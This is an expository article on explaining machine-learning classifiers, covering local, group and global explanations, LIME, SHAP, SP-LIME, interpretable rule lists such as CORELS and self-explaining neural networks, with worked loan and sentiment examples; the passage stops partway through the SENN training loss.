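# Local explanations, self-explaining models and the explanation of groups of cases

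## Explaining one case, a group of cases or a whole model

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, for example loan applications to "approve" or "reject". In machine learning, an algorithm produces the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs fit past examples. The program can be very hard to read. A neural network may combine thousands of numbers to reach one prediction, and inspecting those numbers will not show why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

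Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company owns the function and keeps it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again.

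Many explanations of black-box classifiers are attributions, which are lists of numbers showing how much each feature (an input such as income or age) counted towards the prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, the list might be: credit history −0.4, recent credit inquiries −0.1, income +0.2. Two methods of computing attributions are common in the literature. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear formula around one case. The Shapley value, which most people compute with software called SHAP, is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features.

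An analyst can explain a trained model by fitting a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates it. The surrogate serves as the explanation, an approach known as "post-hoc". Alternatively, a designer can build a self-explaining model by restricting its form from the start, so that the prediction is computed from the same quantities that the user sees. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes alone. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS.

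Self-explaining models differ in how much they reveal at once. Anyone can read the three rules and work out what they imply for one defendant or for all defendants under 25. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which predicts with a linear formula whose coefficients change with each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe SENN as interpretable locally but not globally, and accept this limitation to keep the power of a neural network. They also accept that explanation after the fact may be the only option for a model that has already been trained.

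### One loan decision at three levels

Suppose a bank's classifier rejects an applicant who has a good income, eight months of credit history and three recent inquiries from other lenders. A local explanation accounts for this one prediction, and might be that her short history counted most against her. A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour over all applicants, and might be that missed payments matter most. A group explanation accounts for its behaviour over a subset of applicants. Among people with less than two years of history, for instance, the number of recent inquiries might be the main factor separating approvals from rejections.

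All three statements can be true together. Missed payments are the feature that matters most across the bank's customers, but the applicant has none, so they had little to do with her rejection. She also can't tell from her own explanation whether the bank treats other newcomers to credit the same way.

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, distinguish groups (or subpopulations) that an analyst specifies by listing their members from those specified by a condition, such as "age at least 20". They report that most existing work on group explanation clusters explanations or contrasting examples, which yields groups of cases that the model handles alike. Such a cluster may not match any group a regulator or a customer would recognise. For example, people with short credit histories may be scattered over several clusters.

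Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a formal definition that covers more than one of these levels. Let f be the black box, A a region of the input space, and T a candidate from some class of simple models. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T imitates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is. Then T is an explanation of f on A if it meets two conditions:

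- L(T, f, A) is at most ε above the lowest error that any candidate in the class can reach on A;
- Ω(T) is at most κ, a ceiling on complexity.

For a local explanation, A is a ball of some radius around one case. For a global explanation, A is the whole region in which people intend to use the model. Fossemò and colleagues define only these two, but a group explanation fits the same scheme if A is a region in between, such as all applicants with less than two years of history. The definition compares T only with the best available candidate, so if every candidate imitates f badly, a bad imitation still qualifies.

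### Fidelity, faithfulness, stability and interaction

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs. If a surrogate and the bank's classifier agree on 950 of 1,000 applicants, the fidelity is 95 per cent. Fidelity does not measure how well the surrogate predicts what later happens to the loans. In the experiments in *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely approximated a neural network but predicted the real outcome less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

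An explanation is faithful if it names what the model actually uses. An explanation that lists an applicant's postcode is unfaithful if the classifier never reads the postcode. Usage varies, which causes confusion. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the case being explained, which is fidelity in the sense used here. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask instead whether an explanation's scores indicate the true importance of the features.

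High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, a bank's records might contain two yes-or-no features that always agree: whether the applicant has missed a payment, and whether a debt collector has opened a file. The classifier uses only the first feature and rejects anyone who has missed a payment. A surrogate that uses only the second, and rejects anyone with a collector's file, would match the classifier's decision on every record while relying on a different feature.

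| Missed payment | Collector's file | Classifier | Surrogate | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| Yes | No | Reject | Approve | No |
| No | Yes | Approve | Reject | No |

The surrogate matches the classifier's output for every applicant in the data, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but it attributes every decision to the wrong feature. More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. To find it, an analyst would have to make up an applicant who fits one of the last two rows and run the classifier on that case. An applicant who acts on the explanation and persuades the collector to close the file will still be rejected.

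Rudin makes the same point about re-arrest. Most models that predict it depend on age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race. She argues that something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, which outsiders cannot check directly because the formula is secret. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models. It tests open models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions.

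An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Suppose two applicants differ by ten dollars of income and the classifier gives them nearly the same score. If the method attributes one score to a short credit history and the other to recent inquiries, it is unstable, and neither applicant has much reason to rely on it. A stable method is not necessarily faithful, because a method that gave everybody the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

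Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Extra income might raise the score of an applicant with a short history and do nothing for an applicant with a long one, so no single number for "the effect of income" would be right for both. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a similar loan example, in which income alone may be enough to explain the decision on one applicant, whatever the applicant's age, but still have low relevance across all applicants if outcomes depend on combinations of features.

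### The two-regime example

To check an explanation one needs a model whose workings are known. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, built one that is small enough to work through by hand. It has six features, X1 to X6, all independent of each other and each uniform on [−1, 1]. The output is a number, which one can think of as a score:

- X1 + X2 when X6 is at most 0;
- X3 + X4 when X6 is above 0.

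X6 switches the formula between two regimes, and X5 is never used. Suppose a case has X1 = 0.5, X2 = 0.2, X3 = −0.8, X4 = 0.4, X5 = 0.1 and X6 = −0.3. Because X6 is below zero, the output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If X6 changes to 0.3 and the other values stay the same, the output becomes −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4.

A faithful local explanation of the first case assigns importance to X1 and X2 and none to X3 and X4. For the second case, it does the reverse. Whether it should also include X6 is partly a matter of definition. A small change in X6 does not affect either output, but a change that takes X6 across zero replaces the whole formula. Amoukou and Brunel leave X6 out when they score explanation methods on this model because one could also regard the switch as globally important.

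The example also shows what goes wrong when one simple formula has to cover every case. The linear formula that best fits the model over all cases is (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4) / 2. It gives 0.15 for both cases above, where the model outputs 0.7 and −0.4. Each feature has a variance of 1/3, so the output has a variance of 2/3. The formula's error has a variance of 1/3, so the formula captures half of the variation in the output. It counts as a global explanation under the definition of Fossemò and colleagues if the candidates are linear formulas and the complexity ceiling allows four features. Yet in every case it gives weight to two features that the model did not use.

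If the cases are split at X6 = 0, a linear formula fits each half exactly. The two halves are groups in the sense above, and the group explanation is both simple and correct. The example favours explaining groups because the groups were built into the model. A bank's classifier may have no such clean split, or hundreds of them. The example is also a problem for the demand for stability, because two cases with X6 at −0.01 and 0.01 are close neighbours, yet faithful explanations of them have nothing in common.

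### The claim that groups had been left out

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at New York University, the bank Capital One and the University of São Paulo, raises the question of whether existing methods neglect groups. The researchers had spent a year working on credit scoring with a retail finance institution, where the model developers wanted to know how their model handled different groups of customers. The developers thought an ideal model would learn to use different features for customers with different demographics. The paper's abstract divides current methods into locally linear approximations and self-explanatory models. According to the abstract, both explain each input separately, and "they do not focus on model interpretation at the subpopulation level". To address this, the researchers built an interactive tool that clusters local explanations.

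This was too strong as a description of the whole field in 2020. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) had already introduced global attribution mapping, which groups similar attributions and presents the most central one in each group as the explanation for that subpopulation. A survey of June 2020, *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described the method as a way to find differences in explanations among subpopulations. The remark about self-explanatory models fits SENN well enough but not a list of three rules, which a reader can apply to any group.

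Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022) narrowed the claim in the journal version. They wrote that local explanations "do not scale" to understanding a model's behaviour on a whole dataset, and the abstract no longer mentioned self-explanatory models. They also cited earlier work that clustered SHAP values. The remaining claim is about emphasis, and it has some outside support. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) observes that methods based on groups of similar cases "have been less prominent in the literature". Whether local and self-explaining methods can still explain groups of cases is an empirical question.

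That evidence concerns two questions that are easily confused. One is how the model treats a group, for example which features decide the fate of applicants with short histories. The other is whether the explanations are equally good for every group. The surrogate discussed earlier agreed with the bank's classifier on 950 of 1,000 applicants. If 100 of those applicants have short histories, it might agree on 890 of the other 900 but on only 60 of these 100. The overall fidelity of 95 per cent would then hide a gap of about 39 percentage points between the two groups, and an applicant with a short history would have far less reason to trust her explanation. Such gaps are not hard to calculate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes fidelity computed near a single case and separately for each class.

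There are three main positions on how to explain a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues would explain each prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model around it, and would show users a few representative cases to convey how the whole classifier behaves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would build the explanation into the model when the model can still be chosen, and Rudin goes further and wants to stop the use of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues, like Amoukou and Brunel, would explain groups of cases, but the two teams disagree about whether local explanations are sound enough to build the groups from.

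## The case for explaining each prediction with a local linear model

A sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, may rely on thousands of words and many combinations of them, so a full description of its behaviour would be too long to read. A single prediction can still be easy to explain. The classifier labels the sentence "This is not bad." as positive because "not" and "bad" occur together. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this example to illustrate its main idea, that a model too complex to describe as a whole may be simple near one case.

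Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that explaining a finished model does not reduce its accuracy. People can follow only a short list of rules or a small tree, so a readable model has to be small. The researchers think a model that small will be inaccurate on text and images. Their method needs only the trained model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. If a bank replaces its classifier with a better one, loan officers can keep reading the same kind of explanation, and the bank can compare the two classifiers side by side. The level of detail can also vary with the reader. The researchers mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

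Explaining a single prediction can reveal a problem that an accuracy score misses, as an example in the original LIME paper shows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that was also present in the test posts.

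In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, proponents of local explanations accept that some domains may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, which could rule out a black box altogether. They would also prefer an interpretable model wherever it is as accurate as a black box. Much of their disagreement with Rudin is therefore about how often interpretable models are that accurate.

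### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME works in five steps:

1. It translates the case into an interpretable representation, a string of 1s and 0s marking which understandable components are present. For text the components are words. For images they are "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The classifier itself may use quite different inputs.
2. It makes perturbed versions of the case by switching off components at random.
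3. It turns each version back into something the classifier accepts, such as a sentence with words deleted or an image with patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output.
4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original case.
5. It fits a linear formula with few features to the recorded outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

The running time depends on the number of versions and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, using 5,000 versions to explain a prediction of a random forest (a classifier that combines decision trees, here 1,000 of them) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

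Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the case and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the black box, and f(z) is the probability it gives to the class that the user wants explained.
- G is the set of candidate explanations, here linear formulas, and g is one of them.
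- z′ is the string of 1s and 0s for a perturbed version, and z is the same version in the form that f accepts. The sum runs over all the versions.
- π_x(z) is the proximity weight, equal to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more.

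L is small when g approximates f well near x, and Ω keeps g short enough to read. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME first chooses K features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The sentence "This is not bad." is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose only "not" and "bad" can be removed, and K is 2. This gives four versions of the sentence, and the classifier's outputs for them below are invented. The squared distance is the number of words removed, and σ² is about 1.44, so each word removed halves a version's weight.

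| Version | "not" | "bad" | Classifier's output f | Weight π | Fitted value g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| This is not | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is bad | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error is g = 0.1 + 0.5 × "not" + 0.2 × "bad". Its error is 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.09. LIME would show contributions towards the positive label of 0.5 from "not" and 0.2 from "bad".

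"Bad" gets a positive number because removing it from the full sentence lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. "This is bad" gets an output of only 0.1, but the first comparison counts more because it involves the original sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained a real neural network's prediction for this sentence. Both words got positive weights because only their combination made the sentence positive. A linear formula has no term for a combination, so it splits the combination's effect between the words.

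The fitted value is 0.1 too low for the sentence itself and 0.4 too low for the version without either word. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to users. They acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The representation can also be too weak, since no list of present and absent patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". When they tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features per case, it recovered over 90 per cent of the features that mattered, though later work found classifiers on which it misleads.

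### What LIME does with tables of numbers

According to its documentation, LIME by default divides each numerical feature in a table, such as a set of loan applications, into quartiles and centres its samples on the average of the data rather than on the case. This differs from how LIME is often drawn, as a cloud of points around the case with a straight line fitted through them.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the procedure in detail. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a perturbed version of the case, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Each interpretable feature is 1 if the perturbed value falls into the same bin as the case's value, and 0 otherwise. Because LIME draws each feature separately, the perturbed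 versions lose any correlation between features in the real data.

Few of these versions are close to the case. Each feature has a one-in-four chance of landing in the same bin as the case, so with ten features only about one version in a million shares all ten bins. The weights do little to make the explanation more local. At the width given in the documentation (0.75 times the square root of the number of features), a version that shares no bins with the case gets a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for a version that shares them all.

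A coefficient therefore shows whether having a feature inside its present range raises or lowers the prediction compared with having it outside, as Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe in *bLIMEy*. The applicant with eight months of credit history might be in the lowest quarter for that feature. If all versions have equal weight, and those in the lowest quarter score 0.3 on average while the others average 0.6, the coefficient is −0.3. It does not show the effect of one more month of history. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), binning loses the obvious link between LIME's output and the model's gradient, which is how steeply the prediction changes with each feature.

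As a result, two applicants who fall into the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. An applicant just across a boundary may get a completely different one. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved two results in LIME's favour. LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones when the black box is linear, and features that a model never uses get a coefficient of zero, again apart from noise. Both results assume many samples and no prior feature selection.

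### Replacing the parts of LIME

LIME's developers chose the binning, and other choices are possible. Sokol and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat LIME as the only way to build a local surrogate. Their "build LIME yourself" framework has three modules: the interpretable representation, the sampling of data, and the simple model that generates the explanation. A designer can replace each one, within limits set by the other two.

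For tables, they suggest swapping the first two modules, so that the designer samples real values first and bins them later. LIME bins the data first, so it has to turn a label such as "lowest quarter" back into a number. Since many numbers fit the label, it draws one at random, which is one reason why two runs on the same case can disagree. Sampling first removes this extra draw. The sampler then has to stay close to the case but also reach cases that the black box puts into another class, since otherwise the surrogate has no difference to explain.

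The simple model does not have to be linear. Sokol and colleagues tried both a linear surrogate and a small decision tree on "two moons", an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents, one blue and one red. Near the case they chose, the linear surrogate would have classified part of the red crescent as blue. The tree followed the boundary more closely and produced a readable rule: a point is blue if its horizontal value is at most 0.265 or its vertical value is above 0.609.

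*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) developed the tree version further. In one example, a neural network labelled a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability. LIME gave two neighbouring patches of the image scores of about 0.4 and 0.3. But the probability was 77 per cent with only the first patch visible, and 81 per cent with both. The patches carried overlapping information, which a linear formula that adds up their scores can't express. The probability also depended heavily on the colour used to hide the other patches. Sokol and Flach had filled each hidden patch with its average colour. When they used black instead, the probability with only the first patch visible fell from 77 to 9 per cent.

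LIMEtree fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so a user can ask why the network chose one breed over another. LIME would need a separate formula for each class. The tree grows one level at a time until it imitates the black box closely enough. For each leaf, LIMEtree finds the version of the image that reaches it with the fewest hidden patches, and replaces the leaf's values with the black box's output for that version. Sokol and Flach call this perfect fidelity, but it holds only for those versions and for explanations read off the tree's structure. It also requires each string of 1s and 0s to correspond to exactly one input, which is not true of binned tables.

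In the "This is not bad." example, a tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" reproduces all four outputs exactly, but it needs four leaves, while the linear formula needed two coefficients. If ten words all interacted, a complete tree would have 1,024 leaves.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The other main local attribution comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are now the features, and the payoff is the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way to compute such values for any model. The attribution for feature i is

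φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i is revealed after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

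Two words can be added in only two orders. Let v be the classifier's output in the table above, and let 0.5, the output with neither word, stand for the average prediction. If "not" comes first, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and "bad" then raises it to 0.9. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, and "not" then raises it to 0.9. The average change is (−0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.35 for "not" and (0.5 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.05 for "bad".

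Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Here the two attributions add up to 0.4, which is 0.9 minus 0.5. The rejected loan applicant's three attributions in the previous section add up to −0.3. If those are her Shapley values and the average applicant scores 0.6, her score must be 0.3. LIME's formula is not guaranteed to match the prediction, and in the worked example it gave 0.8 for a sentence that the classifier scored at 0.9.

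Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. They also showed that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and replaces the proximity weights with a particular formula. The new weights are infinite for the complete case and for the version with every feature switched off, so the fit must match the model's output on both. For "This is not bad.", it must give 0.9 for the full sentence and 0.5 for "This is", and the best such fit has coefficients of 0.35 and 0.05.

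The proof of uniqueness takes the function v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of these methods, stresses that the choice of v is still open and affects the result. When the applicant's income is hidden, for instance, v could average over the incomes of all applicants or only of those who resemble her in other respects. Lundberg and Lee define v in the second way, but several of their approximations use the first, which is easier to compute and amounts to assuming that features are independent.

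Recent surveys suggest that SHAP and LIME are the usual choices for explaining a trained model. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology, of whom eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven LIME. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 17 studies that used SHAP and seven that used the next most common method, Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps for images. SHAP and LIME also come first in the list of common methods in *XAI-Arena* (2026). *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a search that found 56 scientific papers using explanation methods to form new hypotheses. Of these, 39 used SHAP, but that share is probably too high because "SHAP" was one of the search terms. All these figures come from interviews and published research, so they are weak evidence of how often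 banks or hospitals use either method in daily work.

### Choosing cases to represent the whole model

A user who wants to judge a whole classifier cannot read thousands of local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues propose to show her a small number, B, chosen so that together they include as many of the important features as possible. They call the procedure SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick". ("Submodular" means that an additional case adds less the more cases the user already has.)

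SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case and puts the results in a table W, where W_ij is the size of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i, without its sign. For text, the overall importance of feature j is the square root of its column total, I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij). The coverage of a set of cases V is

c(V, W, I) = Σ_j 1[some case i in V has W_ij > 0] · I_j

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage is therefore the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of the chosen explanations. Finding the best set of cases is computationally hard, so SP-LIME uses a greedy method that adds the case that raises coverage most at each step. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

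Suppose a bank has explanations for three applicants and a loan officer has time to read two.

| | Missed payments | Income | Credit history | Recent inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Applicant B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Column total | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Importance I | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Applicant A's explanation alone covers 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0, B's covers 1.5 and C's covers 0.8, so SP-LIME picks A first. Adding B would gain nothing, because both features in B's explanation also appear in A's. Adding C gains 0.3 for recent inquiries, so SP-LIME picks C second, although C had the lowest coverage alone. The two explanations together show the officer all four features.

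Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users before they tried it on people. They added ten artificial features that helped to predict the class in the training and validation data but were useless in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least five percentage points apart on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Over 800 runs, this user picked the better forest more often with LIME explanations of cases selected by SP-LIME than with LIME explanations of randomly chosen cases, especially when there were few explanations.

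The coverage function suits the test, which rewards a selection that exposes bad features, but it is less suited to showing how a classifier treats different groups. Suppose extra income raises the scores of applicants with short credit histories and lowers those of applicants with long ones. Because W leaves out the sign of each effect, one explanation that mentions income covers the feature, and showing the opposite effect in an applicant from the other group adds nothing to coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they write that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use a feature differently depending on the other features. They also found it unclear how to extend the selection from text to tables, where every case has a value for every feature.

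## The case for models built to explain themselves

LIME and SHAP describe a finished classifier from the outside, and the description may be wrong. Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, a bank could use the surrogate instead. When the surrogate and the black box agree on 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

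This argument is strongest against a single surrogate for all cases. LIME needs the black box to fit a new formula for each applicant, so the bank could not replace the black box with these formulas even if each were accurate near its own case.

Some of Rudin's other objections apply to local explanations too. An explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them. A judge may also need to combine a score with facts that the model ignores, such as the seriousness of the current charge, which COMPAS leaves out. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. She calculates that if people mistype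 1 per cent of them, more than half of completed surveys will contain an error.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola object that methods such as LIME explain each case separately, so similar inputs can get contradictory explanations. They propose instead to compute the prediction from the explanation, and to control during training how much the explanation changes between similar cases.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

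Rudin argues that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, though many researchers believe otherwise. In one of her projects, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. She and her colleagues entered an interpretable model, which won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize.

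Her theoretical argument is that many different models can usually predict almost equally well when data is limited. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and reasons that, if it is large, it probably contains a readable model. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the readable model may be hard to find. Most of her evidence comes from tabular data. For images, where neural networks have a large advantage, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

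Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker policy would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build, and that companies can charge for predictions from a secret model but not for a few rules that anyone can copy.

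### Models that people can read as a whole

The rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS is short enough to print. This version also uses sex, which she treats as optional:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
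4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when doing so reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list can take impossibly long, but CORELS rules out most lists without testing them and solved this problem in under a minute.

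It is easy to find how the list treats a group. For women aged 18 to 20, it predicts arrest only if they have more than three prior offences. Finding the reason for a single prediction takes more care. *No silver bullet* warns that explanations read from decision trees and rule lists can contain many unnecessary conditions. For a man of 30 with five prior offences, someone following the list would say that he is not aged 18 to 20, does not meet the second rule and has more than three offences. But the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three offences, so his age is irrelevant.

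Rudin also describes models that are too long to read but still give a short, exact reason for each decision. A bank might reject an applicant if any of several hundred conditions holds. One condition could be a short credit history and at least one bad past trade; another could be at least four bad past trades. The bank needs to show a rejected applicant only one condition that she meets. She can check it, and it explains the rejection whatever else is in her file.

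### Building a self-explaining neural network

SENN also explains one case at a time, but with a neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build it up from a linear formula:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

They say people can interpret this formula because x₁ to xₙ are measured features, each coefficient θᵢ shows how its feature contributes, and the contributions add up without affecting one another.

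The next step is to let the coefficients depend on the case. Leaving out θ₀ for simplicity, the formula becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

A neural network computes the coefficients. It might give income a large coefficient for a loan applicant with a short credit history and a coefficient near zero for one with a long history.

This formula is nearly as flexible as any neural network, and without further limits it is no easier to interpret. In the first case of the two-regime example, X1 was 0.5, X2 was 0.2, X5 was 0.1 and the output was 0.7. The coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) give 0.7, but so do (0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0), which attribute the whole output to a feature that the model never uses. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the coefficients to change slowly, so that near each case the network behaves like a linear formula with those coefficients.

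They then replace the raw features with concepts, h₁(x) to h_k(x), because a single pixel means little to a person. A concept can be the sum of several inputs, a feature an expert designed, the distance to a typical example, or something the network learns. A doctor might want concepts such as how rugged or elongated a piece of tissue looks.

In the last step they replace addition with a more general function g. A self-explaining model then has the form

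f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x))

and meets five conditions:

1. g is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each term θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).
2. g never falls when one of these terms rises.
3. The coefficients θ are "locally difference-bounded" by the concepts h.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. k is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts and coefficients, (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), for that case. Ordinary linear models fit the definition, as do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a case with the most similar known cases. A model is called a SENN when a neural network computes the coefficients.

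Condition 3 is a precise form of stability. For every case x₀ there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

The bars denote the length of a vector. If two nearby cases have similar concepts, their coefficients must be similar too. L and δ can vary from case to case, so the coefficients may change faster in some places than in others.

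### The training loss

Simple addition satisfies conditions 1 and 2, and the designer has to judge conditions 4 and 5 for each application. To encourage condition 3 and learn useful concepts, SENN minimises a loss with three parts:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

L_y measures the error in predicting the true class y. L_θ is the stability penalty, and L_h measures how much information the concepts lose about the input. λ and ξ weight the penalties.

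The stability penalty comes from the chain rule. Suppose that the coefficients were fixed, so that the prediction depended on x only through the concepts z = h(x). The chain rule would then give

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J_h(x)

Here ∇ₓf is the gradient, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each input, and ∇_z f lists how fast it changes with each concept. J_h(x), the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each concept changes with each input. If the coefficients are to mean what they mean in a linear formula, θ(x) should equal ∇_z f. Since this is hard to enforce directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put θ(x) in place of ∇_z f and penalise the mismatch:

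L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

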